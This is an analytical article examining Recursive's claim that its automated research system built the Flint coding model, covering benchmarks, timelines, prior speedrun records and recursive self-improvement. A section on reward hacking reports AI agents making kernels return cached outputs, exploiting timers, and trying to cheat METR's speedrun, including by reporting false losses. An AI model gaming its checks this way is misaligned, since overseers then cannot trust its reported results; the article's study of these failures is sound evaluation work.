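Recursive gives no example of the machine's work on data, optimizers, training recipes or infrastructure. A model learns to code mainly from its data and training. Its architecture only affects how well it can learn, and good compression only preserves what it has learned. The documented work therefore explains mostly why Flint is fast, and much less why it is good at coding.

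Research on data is also harder to automate. To find out whether a new filter helps, a developer has to compare a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on the original data. If the filter improves a coding score by half a point and two identical training runs typically differ by a full point, a single comparison is almost useless. Repeating the comparison takes more compute, and an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. Many choices also depend on what the developer wants, such as how much ordinary English to include in a coding model's training data.

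Recursive's claim is still plausible. Some data work can be scored with little compute, such as finding duplicate files or checking whether example programs run, and so can some infrastructure work, such as keeping more of the chips busy during training. Recursive's description is consistent with the machine mainly doing jobs like these, in which case its contribution to data and training was real but similar in kind to its work on kernels. The description is also consistent with the machine deciding what Flint should learn from and in what order, which would be considerably more impressive.

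### What people decided

Staff at Recursive probably chose the product, the targets and the starting design. The company calls Flint a practical test of the Eureka Machine, and people running a test normally choose its task and targets. A baseline also existed before the machine began its architecture search.

Staff may also have supplied the main idea behind the architecture. Recursive describes the search as one for a design that would run faster "by activating fewer parameters per token", so the instructions already included the method, and the machine's job was to find the best numbers. In the announcement, Recursive credits the machine only with varying the experts and widths. It doesn't mention who chose the attention design, which greatly reduces the amount of reading in long conversations. If all 49 layers attended to the whole text, reading each earlier token would take 3.5 times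 as much work.

Other parts of the division of labour are guesswork. People probably wrote or at least approved the tests that scored each trial, since a system that can change its own tests can easily cheat. They probably also approved the final architecture before paying to train it, because a mistake there would have wasted much of the four months. Recursive hasn't confirmed either step, though both would be normal practice.

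The compression recipe is the best evidence that the machine contributed ideas of its own. Recursive writes that the machine itself quantized the output layer, against common practice, and added the distillation stage. Taken literally, this means the machine made a choice that many engineers would have avoided and then found a way to deal with the consequences. But Recursive's account would also be true if an engineer had noticed how large the output layer was and told the machine to try compressing it.

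## Do Flint's test scores and four-month schedule show that the automation worked?

Flint's scores and schedule show that a small team working with the Eureka Machine could build a competitive small model in a few months. They are much weaker evidence of how much the machine contributed, because a skilled team might have got similar results without it. Recursive's summary also makes some of the scores sound more impressive than they are.

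### The six benchmarks

Recursive tested Flint on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that a program can mark. Flint works as an agent in three of them and gives a single reply in the other three.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Recursive's test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete technical jobs on a command line | Agent, with internet access; solutions found online counted as failures |
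| SWE-Bench Pro v2 | Make changes to real software projects | Agent, no internet access |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix problems in real Python projects | Agent, no internet access |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve programming-contest problems | Single reply |
| IFBench | Follow unusual instructions about the form of an answer | Single reply |
| IFEval | Follow simpler instructions, such as a word limit | Single reply |

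Recursive ran each test at least five times and reported the average share of tasks that Flint solved in one attempt. Repeating the tests is good practice because results vary a lot between runs. In *Does the code compile?*, Ivanov (2026) tested five other local models on six programming tasks. One model, gpt-oss-120b, solved all six in its first run but solved one of them only once in five runs.

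Recursive also allowed the agent up to five hours per task. At 125 tokens per second, a laptop could generate 2.25 million tokens in that time. Few people would wait that long for an answer, so the agentic scores may be higher than a laptop user would see in ordinary work.

The chart at the top of Recursive's announcement plots speed against the mean of all six scores. Two of the six, IFBench and IFEval, measure how well a model follows instructions, not how well it codes. According to 杨, Flint had the highest IFBench score of the models compared. Following instructions is useful in a coding assistant, but including it makes the average a flattering summary of a model that Recursive advertises for coding.

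### Flint against other models

Recursive's main claim about quality is that Flint leads in agentic coding among mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters. 杨 lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 and a model called Laguna among those it beats. Recursive says only that Flint "rivals" the coding performance of dense models with 25 to 40 billion parameters.

"Rivals" overstates Flint's performance against at least one model, the dense Qwen 3.8 27B, which reportedly beats Flint on four of the six benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen scores 73.0% and Flint scores 54.9%.

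Flint does reach its score with far less computation, since Qwen uses nearly eleven times as many parameters per token. A developer writing on Pedal Assist Coding found Qwen 3.8 27B competent but too slow for daily use on both an M5 Mac and Nvidia's DGX Spark. A developer in that position might accept a weaker model that answers five times faster.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which tasks the faster model fails. Ivanov didn't test Flint, but did test Qwen 3.8 27B and a variant of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model whose size matches the baseline for Flint's architecture. The Qwen3.6 variant generated tokens three times as fast, but passed 17 of its 30 attempts, while the dense 27B model passed 28. The variant's failures were concentrated in three of the six tasks. It solved one of these in two runs out of five and the other two never, while it solved the remaining three tasks every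 time. Extra speed makes it quicker to retry a failed task, but that doesn't help when the model fails the task every time. An independent test of this kind on Flint would show whether it has the same weakness.

Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* lists Terminal-Bench scores for several much larger open models. Despite the similar name, Ricursive is a different company, which uses AI to design chips. Flint comes within two points of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scores 56.4% and has 550 billion parameters, almost fourteen times as many as Flint. However, Nemotron has the lowest score on the list, and Ricursive's own 65-billion-parameter Ripple scores 80.5%.

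The highest scores are further from Flint's. *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents*, by the coding-agent developer Cline, reports 88.8% for the open model Kimi K3 after an AI agent spent 17 hours working on the software around the model. Scores on this benchmark depend on that software as well as on the model, so small differences between developers' figures mean little, but a gap of 34 points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

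Even these comparisons use a test that is now too easy for the best models. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 and LiveCodeBench as legacy tests. The company's main index now uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 for coding.

Older tests can hide large differences between models. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder version of a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. On the earlier version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Cognition's SWE-2 scored 50.0%. On the new one, they scored 45.5% and 23.9%, so the gap grew from 4.6 points to 21.6. Cognition also found that open models, especially Western ones, had a lot of room to improve. Recursive doesn't claim that Flint matches the leading models. It advises users to split complex jobs into smaller ones and warns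 that Flint "may need more guidance" than larger closed models.

### Why Flint scored higher on the harder test

Flint's best-known score is also the hardest to interpret. Flint solved 89.7% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro v2 but only 74.2% of those in SWE-Bench Verified, which is supposed to be easier. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the original Pro benchmark as the more difficult of the two. Pro's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while Verified has 500 tasks, all in Python. Chance can't explain the 15.5-point gap, because the random error in Flint's Verified score is only about two points.

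The most likely explanation is that the second version of Pro corrected faults in the first. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the original Pro tasks were broken. For example, a model could fix the bug and still fail because the test requires a particular function name that the instructions never mention.

A rough calculation shows how much this could change scores. In June, Microsoft AI (2026) reported that MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on the original benchmark. If all the broken tasks were impossible and the new version simply dropped them, the same model would score 75% on the remaining tasks. On the same assumptions, Flint's 89.7% would be about 63% on the original benchmark. Both figures are hypothetical, because some broken tasks probably accept wrong answers instead and the new version may differ in other ways. But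 Flint's 89.7% is not comparable with results on the original test.

OpenAI stopped using Verified in February 2026, and its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons. Some of the benchmark's tests are flawed, which can lower a model's score. Some of its tasks and solutions have also leaked into training data, which can raise a score. Flint's 74.2% could therefore understate or overstate its ability.

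Another possible cause is the way Recursive developed the model. The company refers to "our target benchmarks", and an automated system that chooses recipes by their benchmark scores will tend to favour whatever raises those scores. Some of the increase may be luck. If the system tries 100 equally good recipes and random variation moves each score by about one point, the top scorer will look about two and a half points better than average, although it is no better. People make the same mistake, but the effect is usually smaller because they try fewer recipes. The usual protection is to choose a recipe using one set of tests and report results on another. Recursive's announcement doesn't mention this.

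Scores for other models on the same two tests would help distinguish between these explanations. If most models do better on Pro v2 than on Verified, the tests explain the odd result. If Flint is unusual in doing so, its training deserves a closer look.

### What Flint 1.1 fixed

In December 2026 Recursive released Flint 1.1, which makes fewer tool-call errors than the original. Recursive kept the original's pretrained base and redid only the post-training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and code. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and work as an agent.

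A tool call is a written request from the model to the software around it, such as to open a file or run a test. It has to follow the software's exact format. If the model leaves out the file's name or invents an option, the call fails, even if the model had the right idea about the bug. The agent then has to try again, which takes time and adds useless text to the conversation.

Since the base model stayed the same, the original Flint probably had the coding knowledge but had learned the wrong habits for using it. According to Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, this can happen when a model practises in one fixed environment. The model may learn features specific to that environment, including the design of its tools, so its gains don't carry over to a different one. Held-back tasks from the same environment won't reveal the problem, because they share those features.

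Recursive's choice of tests would have made such a fault hard to see. It ran Terminal-Bench with an agent program called Terminus 2, which CAIS describes as working only through the command line, without any specific tools. For the two SWE-Bench tests it used mini-swe-agent, which is similarly bare. Programs that people use every day, such as Claude Code and Cline, give the model more tools, with stricter formats. Flint could do well in the bare programs and still do poorly in these.

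Other developers have had the same problem. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that SWE-1.6 overthought problems and checked its own work too often during training. It still scored 11% higher than its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro, and Cognition concluded that the benchmark does not measure part of what makes a model pleasant to use.

The update slightly weakens the original schedule as evidence. Recursive took under four months to reach its target scores, then needed more time to make the model reliable in the tools that its customers use. Most software needs fixes after release, so this doesn't count much against the Eureka Machine. But the targets, whoever chose them, didn't measure the fault in the first version, which suggests that reaching them was easier to automate than judging whether they were the right ones.

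### How long comparable teams took

Four months is quick, but other small teams have built models from scratch at a similar pace. Many new coding models aren't a fair comparison because they were built on existing models. Willison's *Ornith-1.0* describes one such family, which DeepReinforce built on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, so it avoided pretraining.

Arcee AI is a better match. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that this American startup, with about 30 staff, had trained its Trinity family of models in six months for $20 million. The largest has 400 billion parameters, ten times as many as Flint, and about 13 billion of them are active.

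Ricursive gives no schedule for Ripple, but it reports spending $32 million in total on the model's research and development, including the small-scale experiments, the synthetic data and the final training run. It also cites the American laboratory Reflection, which reported that its 501-billion-parameter model Beam took four weeks to pretrain and four more to post-train. Those eight weeks don't include the research that came before.

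| Model | Total parameters | Reported time | Team | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | 40 billion | Under 4 months | "Small team" | Not stated |
| Trinity family | Up to 400 billion | 6 months | About 30 staff in the company | $20 million |
| Ripple-65B Preview | 65 billion | Not stated | Not stated | $32 million |
| Beam | 501 billion | 8 weeks of training only | Not stated | Not stated |

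Arcee built several models in six months, one of them far larger than Flint, so it is hard to argue that Flint could not have been built in four months without the Eureka Machine. But Flint had to meet a higher standard, because small models improved a good deal during 2026. Making it fast on laptops also required engineering that the other developers may have skipped. Ricursive, for example, used no custom kernels or quantization when training Ripple.

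The amount of computation in Flint's final training run probably wasn't the main constraint. A common estimate for the arithmetic in pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Recursive hasn't published the number of tokens used to train Flint. If it used 12 trillion, the figure for Ripple, training would have taken an estimated 1.8 × 10²³ operations. Ripple has 26 times as many active parameters, so it would need 26 times as many operations for the same text. A thousand chips, each sustaining 200 trillion operations per second, could train Flint in about ten days. Most of its four months therefore probably went on preparing data, running experiments, post-training and optimising the result. Automated research could shorten this work, but so could an experienced team that already knew what to try.

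The four-month figure also depends on when the count began. In May, The Next Web described Recursive as a four-month-old company, so it was about nine months old when it released Flint. Recursive spent some of the earlier months building the Eureka Machine, and staff may also have set up training software and collected data before the official start. Including the time spent building the machine would be unfair if Recursive uses it for many later models, but leaving that time out makes the first project look faster than it was.

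### The missing control group

To find out how much the Eureka Machine helped, Recursive would need to know what the same people would have achieved without it. Ideally, two equally skilled teams would start with the same computing power and the same goal, and only one would have the machine. The other would use ordinary coding agents, as almost any AI developer does in 2026. The experiment would need repeating because one pair of teams might differ by luck, and no company is likely to pay for several models it doesn't need.

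Without such a comparison, Flint's quality and schedule have several other plausible causes.

Recursive's staff are unusually experienced, and people who have led research at large laboratories can avoid many failed experiments. This team would probably have built a good small model quickly at any well-funded company.

They could also draw on published recipes. For Ripple, Ricursive's engineers started from the methods behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and tested changes on small models. Most of the changes came from other groups' papers. Ricursive reports that at 4 billion parameters, the final recipe needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that Olmo 3's did for similar performance on code. Part of that gain came from putting more code in the training data, which would help a general model less. Still, a team that reads the literature carefully can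 make very large improvements, and Recursive had access to the same papers.

Synthetic data is a third possibility. Developers often use a strong model to write exercises, solutions and records of an agent at work, then train a smaller model on them, which passes on some of the strong model's ability. Recursive hasn't described Flint's training data in enough detail to show how much of it came from other models. If much of it did, Flint's coding scores would partly reflect the work of whoever built those models.

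Recursive also had plenty of money for computing. With enough chips, a team can run many experiments at once and get each result sooner. The Eureka Machine may have made this possible, since 20 people can't supervise thousands of experiments by hand. In that case the chips and the automation were useful only together, and dividing the credit between them would make little sense.

Recursive could get better evidence without building a second model. It could remove the machine's changes one at a time and measure how much speed or accuracy Flint loses, much as Nvidia did for the custom kernels. These tests would show how much each change helped, but not how soon an engineer would have found it.

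To measure the time saved, the company could list suitable jobs within its next project, such as writing a kernel or testing a data filter. It could then randomly assign each job to staff using the Eureka Machine or staff using ordinary tools. With enough jobs, differences in difficulty would roughly cancel out.

### How well people judge the time AI saves

With no experiment, Recursive's staff could still estimate how long Flint would have taken without the machine, but such estimates can be badly wrong. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tested estimates of this kind in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose for each task whether the developer could use AI.

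Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had reduced it by 20%, but their tasks had taken 19% longer than they would have without AI.

That result is now out of date as a measurement of AI tools, because the developers mostly used models from early 2025 and agents have become far more capable since. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant to Flint. They had just done the work themselves, yet they believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. One plausible reason is that writing code with AI takes less effort, and people mistake this for taking less time.

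METR then ran a larger experiment with newer tools, reported in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first study now finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considered even these figures unreliable and thought the real benefit was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were often the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so leaving them out lowered the measured benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once while doing something else, which made it hard to record how long a task took.

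Recursive would face the same difficulties. Its researchers joined the company to automate research, and they might resist doing half their work without the system they built. The Eureka Machine also runs many experiments in parallel, so an hour of its work isn't comparable to an hour of a person's. METR's results are a reason to distrust any claimed speed-up that rests only on the recollection of the people involved. They aren't evidence that the machine slowed Flint down, because it does a different job from a 2025 coding assistant and works best on tasks with automatic scores.

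### What the results imply about share and speed-up

The speed-up depends on how long the work would have taken without the Eureka Machine. If the same staff would have needed six months, as Arcee did for its models, the work went about 1.5 times as fast. If experienced people with ordinary coding agents would also have taken four months, there was no speed-up. If the work would have taken a year, it went three times as fast, but no evidence from comparable teams supports a figure that high. These figures measure only calendar time, and the machine might have let fewer people do the work in the same time.

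A confirmed speed-up would set a minimum for AI's share of the work. If the same team, working at the same pace, finished in two thirds of the time (a speed-up of 1.5), it must have handed over at least a third of its work, even if the AI did that part instantly. A speed-up of 3 would mean it handed over at least two thirds.

Automating even a large share of the work may save little time. Flint's benchmark scores can't show whether the automation worked, because they would be the same either way.

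## What had the Eureka Machine achieved before Flint, and who has checked it?

Before Flint, the Eureka Machine's main public results were three benchmark records Recursive announced on 11 June 2026. They are easier to judge than Flint because each benchmark had a known previous best. Two of the three improvements were under 3%. Outsiders can rerun the code the system produced, but they can't check how much help the system had.

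Socher's company published the results as "First Steps Toward Automated AI Research", a title Socher reused for the July talk. According to Loop Daily (2026), a digest of AI news, Socher called the system version 0.1 of the Eureka Machine and credited it, not the team, with the ideas and code.

| Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Prediction error, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 | 2.8% lower |
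| NanoGPT speedrun | Training time | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds | 2.8% shorter |
| SOL-ExecBench | Mean score, with 1 as the hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 | 18% of the remaining gap closed |

### NanoChat

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy created the NanoChat task for agents that run experiments unattended. An agent has five minutes on one chip to train a small language model, and it tries to minimize the model's prediction error. This error is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits a perfect compressor using the model's predictions would need to store each byte of text. Recursive cut it from 0.9372 to 0.9109.

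The previous best came from autoresearch@home, a project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked on the task together. Recursive's solution also learned faster, reaching the score of Karpathy's original overnight run in roughly 23% less training time than the community's best solution. That comparison uses an older, easier score. The community's solution might have needed far longer to reach 0.9109, or might never have reached it.

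Recursive's best result came from a starting point that Karpathy had already tuned. In a second test, the system started with a deliberately basic model that scored 1.059 bits per byte and lowered the score to 0.9344, still narrowly beating the community. If the two searches were equally thorough, the tuned starting point improved the final score by about 0.0235, nearly as much as the best result's lead of 0.0263 over the community. Recursive also warns that the models inside its system may already have learned the public techniques, so the second test doesn't prove that the system rediscovered them.

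The system achieved its gains by changing the architecture, the optimizer, the compiler settings and several other things. One of the largest improvements came from giving the model a richer memory for nearby text.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets the target at a loss of 3.28 on a sample of web text. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants can change almost anything except the data, and they have cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 80 seconds.

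A saving of 2.2 seconds is respectable when so much time had already been cut from the record. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students took 0.6 seconds off the record in May 2026, after dozens of failed experiments.

METR (2026) estimated, partly from interviews with two of the contest's most prolific contributors, that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, Recursive's gain would take one person about 44 hours, or just over a working week. One of the contributors recalled spending about 28 hours on one change that saved 3.1%. METR considers its estimate very uncertain and probably too low, because it leaves out much of the time people spend reading and discussing ideas.

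### SOL-ExecBench

SOL-ExecBench is Nvidia's benchmark for kernels written by AI agents. Its 235 problems come from 124 AI models. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a later paper on the same benchmark, gives the scoring formula, which in simpler notation is

score = (B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L))

Here T is the kernel's running time, B is a baseline kernel's running time, and L is the "speed of light", the shortest time the chip could take. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and one that fails scores 0.

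If the baseline takes 10 microseconds and the limit is 1, a kernel with the old average score of 0.699 would take about 4.9 microseconds, and one with Recursive's average of 0.754 would take about 3.9. In practical terms, this is the largest of the three improvements. Recursive's 18% is the 0.055 rise in score divided by 0.301, the gap between the old average and a perfect score.

Because failures score zero, repairing about 18 broken kernels so that each scored 0.7 would raise the average as much as making all 235 somewhat faster. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports a median score of 0.732 for its own AI optimiser. That median isn't comparable with Recursive's mean, but it suggests that the Eureka Machine was improving on work that other AI systems could already do competently.

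### What outsiders can check

Recursive released code from all three sets of experiments. Anyone with eight H100s can run the speedrun solution in less than two minutes, plus setup time, and check whether it reaches the target. That makes the June results much easier to verify than most claims about automated research.

The code can't confirm Socher's claim that the system invented the ideas, because a change to an optimizer looks the same whether an agent thought of it or an engineer suggested it. The code also doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much computing the search used.

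The speedrun also has an official list of records. Because chips vary slightly, contestants rerun the existing record on their own machine and time their new code against it. In one case METR describes, the official record was 86.10 seconds. On the contestant's machine, the record code took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22. The maintainer confirmed the 0.52-second improvement and subtracted it from the official time, giving 85.58 seconds.

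Recursive appears to have submitted its solution. A post by Yiping Wang on the day of the announcement, collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61*, gives the time as 77.34 seconds and links to the contest's code repository. The small difference from 77.5 may come from this kind of adjustment. But anyone can submit code to the repository, so the link doesn't show that the maintainers ever accepted the record. Without that confirmation, 77.5 seconds is Recursive's own measurement. Either figure is an improvement of under 3%.

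The NanoChat comparison depends more on Recursive's judgement. The company removed what it called minor reward hacks from the community's best solution, then ran the retest itself, averaging ten runs. This was reasonable, but it meant Recursive decided which of its rival's tricks were legitimate.

### Reward hacking

Recursive reportedly saw reward hacking in its own experiments, including kernels that returned cached outputs or exploited the timer. A benchmark usually runs a kernel many times to get a reliable measurement. If the inputs stay the same, the kernel can save its first answer and return it on every later run, which is fast but useless in practice. A kernel can exploit the timer because a graphics chip works through a queue of jobs, and a poorly written timer may stop when the work has been queued but not finished.

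Recursive says it screens every promising result for reward hacks and random variation before treating it as progress. It also chose these three benchmarks partly because it could harden their scoring programs against cheating. For example, changing a kernel's inputs between runs defeats simple caching. This screening needs constant updating because, as *CompoundingKernel* points out, a system that is good at finding fast kernels is also good at finding weaknesses in the program that checks them. A wrong kernel usually doesn't crash, so someone has to look for the error.

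METR had to strengthen its own version of the speedrun several times after its agents tried to cheat. It took control of the timer, checked that the model was untrained when the clock started, and calculated the loss itself so that agents couldn't report a false one. The agents then found subtler shortcuts. One solution stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target, and another froze part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. Both save time, but the speedrun's maintainer said they should be rejected because they depend so closely on the exact target.

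Random variation between training runs can also look like progress. In METR's experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both seemed to find improvements, but these disappeared when METR reran the models' solutions.

### AI agents in the speedrun's official records

AI agents have improved very quickly at this kind of task. In 2025, researchers turned the speedrun's history into a benchmark in which agents had to reproduce improvements people had already made. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

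By March 2026 the official list credited AI agents with four of its 77 records, each shared with a person. METR classified all 77 in a note the following month by how original each idea was and where it came from. It rated the four AI contributions as shallow or moderate, and none as "deep" or "breakthrough". One agent, Station, also noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

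Four records are too few to show that AI has shallower ideas than people. METR found the four similar to a random sample of recent human contributions. Shallow and moderate ideas account for most of the contest's progress anyway. The list omits failed attempts, how much computing each agent used and how closely people directed it. The same information is missing for Recursive's June results.

METR filled in some of these gaps in July by running six AI models itself. Each worked alone for up to five days, with 32 H100s and a budget of $10,000. They started from a record training time of 85.56 seconds, set in March. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%. The maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought only 50% to 60% of those gains came from changes worth adopting.

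METR also calculated the budget above which a person would have achieved more for the same money. For Opus 4.8, it was $3,300. This threshold depends heavily on the cost of human progress, which METR put at $2,500 for each 1%. If the true cost were $1,000, the threshold would fall to $120, and if it were $10,000, the threshold would rise to $14,400.

Recursive's 2.8% is nearly double the best of these results, and it came from a faster starting point. This is weak evidence that the Eureka Machine is better at this than a single model in a simple harness, because Recursive may have spent far more than $10,000 or used a stronger model. The people in the contest spent very little on computing. The two METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, for about $3,000 to $4,000 each in chip time. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said.

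### Prime Intellect's experiments

The AI company Prime Intellect has tested agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Agents can change the optimizer and related settings, but faster kernels don't help. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. The experiment used about 14,000 chip-hours, or 73 days on an eight-chip machine.

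By August, the human record had dropped to 2,600 steps, although the maintainers hadn't yet accepted it. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger experiment from that month, with 153 runs by 18 models. The agents had no internet access, because earlier ones had focused too much on other contestants' submissions. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and had to find every improvement themselves. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times with random seeds it couldn't change. The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts.

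| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3, best setup | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The stronger models won by running better experiments. They repeated borderline results before rejecting them, and retested failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Weaker models often abandoned an idea after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

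Small differences in the table mean little, because two attempts by the same model in the same setup were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts and continued only the most promising, so the scores show what a model can do on a good attempt. Fable 5's lead of 194 steps over the next model is too large to dismiss as variation between attempts.

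The spread also suggests that METR's July results were soon out of date. Fable 5 closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8 and ten times as much as GPT-5.5, the two models that did best in METR's tests. Still, agents can lag far behind people over longer periods. Prime Intellect cites a separate test by the company Intology, in which agents had about 2.7 days and recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months.

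These experiments make Recursive's June results more believable but less distinctive. General-purpose models can now run this kind of search for days with little more than a rulebook and an instruction to keep going. If the Eureka Machine uses such models, some of its success is due to them. A fair test of Recursive's own contribution would run the same model on the same budget, once inside the Eureka Machine and once in a plain harness.

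### From short tests to a whole model

Discoveries from the speedrun have sometimes been useful far beyond it. The best example is Muon, an optimizer invented for the contest and later adopted by the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both very large models. Jordan also scaled up an early speedrun recipe to 1.5 billion parameters and matched an older GPT-2 model for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. By January 2026, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) reproduces, improvements that often came from the speedrun had helped cut the cost of training a GPT-2-level model to about $73, from the $43,000 or so that OpenAI spent in 2019.

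Other discoveries work only on small models. Jordan accepts that some speedrun techniques probably won't scale, and *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, an analysis of the contest, notes that it can't capture effects that appear only at larger sizes. Flint has more than 300 times as many parameters as the speedrun model, and a different design. The maintainer also complained that the settings METR's agents had adjusted made the speedrun model train faster but would be "less useful for helping out on other models".

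Experiments at Flint's scale also take far more computing. One speedrun attempt uses eight chips for less than 80 seconds. Training Flint may have taken a thousand chips ten days, a rough estimate based on another model's training data. If so, one full attempt used as much chip time as about 1.4 million speedrun attempts. A system that succeeds by trying thousands of options therefore has to work with small models and judge which results will carry over to larger ones, a skill the speedrun doesn't test.

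Building a model also involves choices that have no agreed score, such as whether a small gain in coding is worth a loss in general knowledge. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) similarly separates tasks that a program can score, like the speedrun, from research that needs human reviewers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

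The June results make it quite believable that the Eureka Machine found a fast architecture and wrote good kernels for Flint, since those jobs closely resemble the benchmarks, but they are little help in judging what it contributed to Flint's training data.

Agents can nevertheless handle a whole stage of model-building when they have a good metric to optimize. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents post-trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, in 104 hours for about $12,000. They raised its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 for the version post-trained by its maker, Alibaba. On a second set of similar tasks, withheld from the agents, the score rose from 9.2 to 48.2, so they hadn't simply tuned the model to the first set. They combined known methods and fixed problems they found through their own measurements. But they began with a finished base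 model, and people had already chosen what to measure.

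## Is Flint a case of AI improving itself?

On the published evidence, Flint isn't a case of AI improving itself. The Eureka Machine helped to build Flint, but Recursive's account of the project doesn't describe Flint doing any work inside the Eureka Machine, or indicate whether building Flint made the machine better at research. In May, five months before Flint's release, Socher told Brandom (2026), in the TechCrunch interview *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, that anyone can ask an AI to make something else better, such as a machine learning system or a letter. "But that's not recursive self-improvement," Socher said. "That's just improvement." He added that nobody had yet achieved recursive self-improvement (RSI).

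By that standard, Flint is a separate model that an AI helped to make. Flint would count towards recursive self-improvement if the model, or the experience of building it, made the Eureka Machine better at research.

### Does Flint improve the Eureka Machine?

Flint would close the loop most directly by running inside the Eureka Machine, where it could write code for experiments or generate training examples for whichever model writes that code. Recursive mentions neither use in describing how it built Flint. It presents the loop as an aim, "building a research process that improves with each model it produces", which it could sincerely hold even if Flint never ran an experiment.

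Flint might not help the machine much. It scores 54.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, far below the best open models, so using it in place of a stronger model would probably make the machine worse at research. It could still take over routine jobs because it is cheap to run. Suppose each experiment costs $10, with $2 going to the model that writes the code and $8 to the chips that run it. If Flint wrote the code for free, the same budget would buy 25% more experiments. Flint would then be part of a self-improvement loop, but the gain would come only once, because another free model couldn't reduce the cost of writing code any further.

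A better argument for a partial loop is based on what the system kept from the project. According to the slides for Socher's July talk, it uses useful context saved from earlier experiments to choose new ones. It can skip the designs that failed and begin with the recipes that worked if it still has its records from Flint when Recursive starts another model. The company may also have better tools than before, because training infrastructure written for Flint can train other models and a test that caught one kind of cheating can catch it again.

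BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, a summary of the June benchmarks, describes one change to the research system itself. As the system got better at searching, its evaluator, which decides whether a result is genuine, developed too, partly with AI assistance. This is the closest that accounts of Recursive's work come to describing an AI improving the system that makes the improvements. But it happened before Flint, and people apparently did some of the work. Socher said in July that small automated research projects are "kind of a weak form" of RSI, but then said that they usually aren't RSI at all.

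The case against even a partial loop is that a system can accumulate results without getting better at producing them. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, distinguishes updates produced by a system's existing improvement process from changes to the process itself. A new objective or a new rule for selecting candidates would change the process, provided the system keeps it for later rounds. By this standard, a record of failed architectures is an ordinary product of the Eureka Machine. A better rule for predicting which small experiments will work at full size would be a change to the machine, but Recursive doesn't report one.

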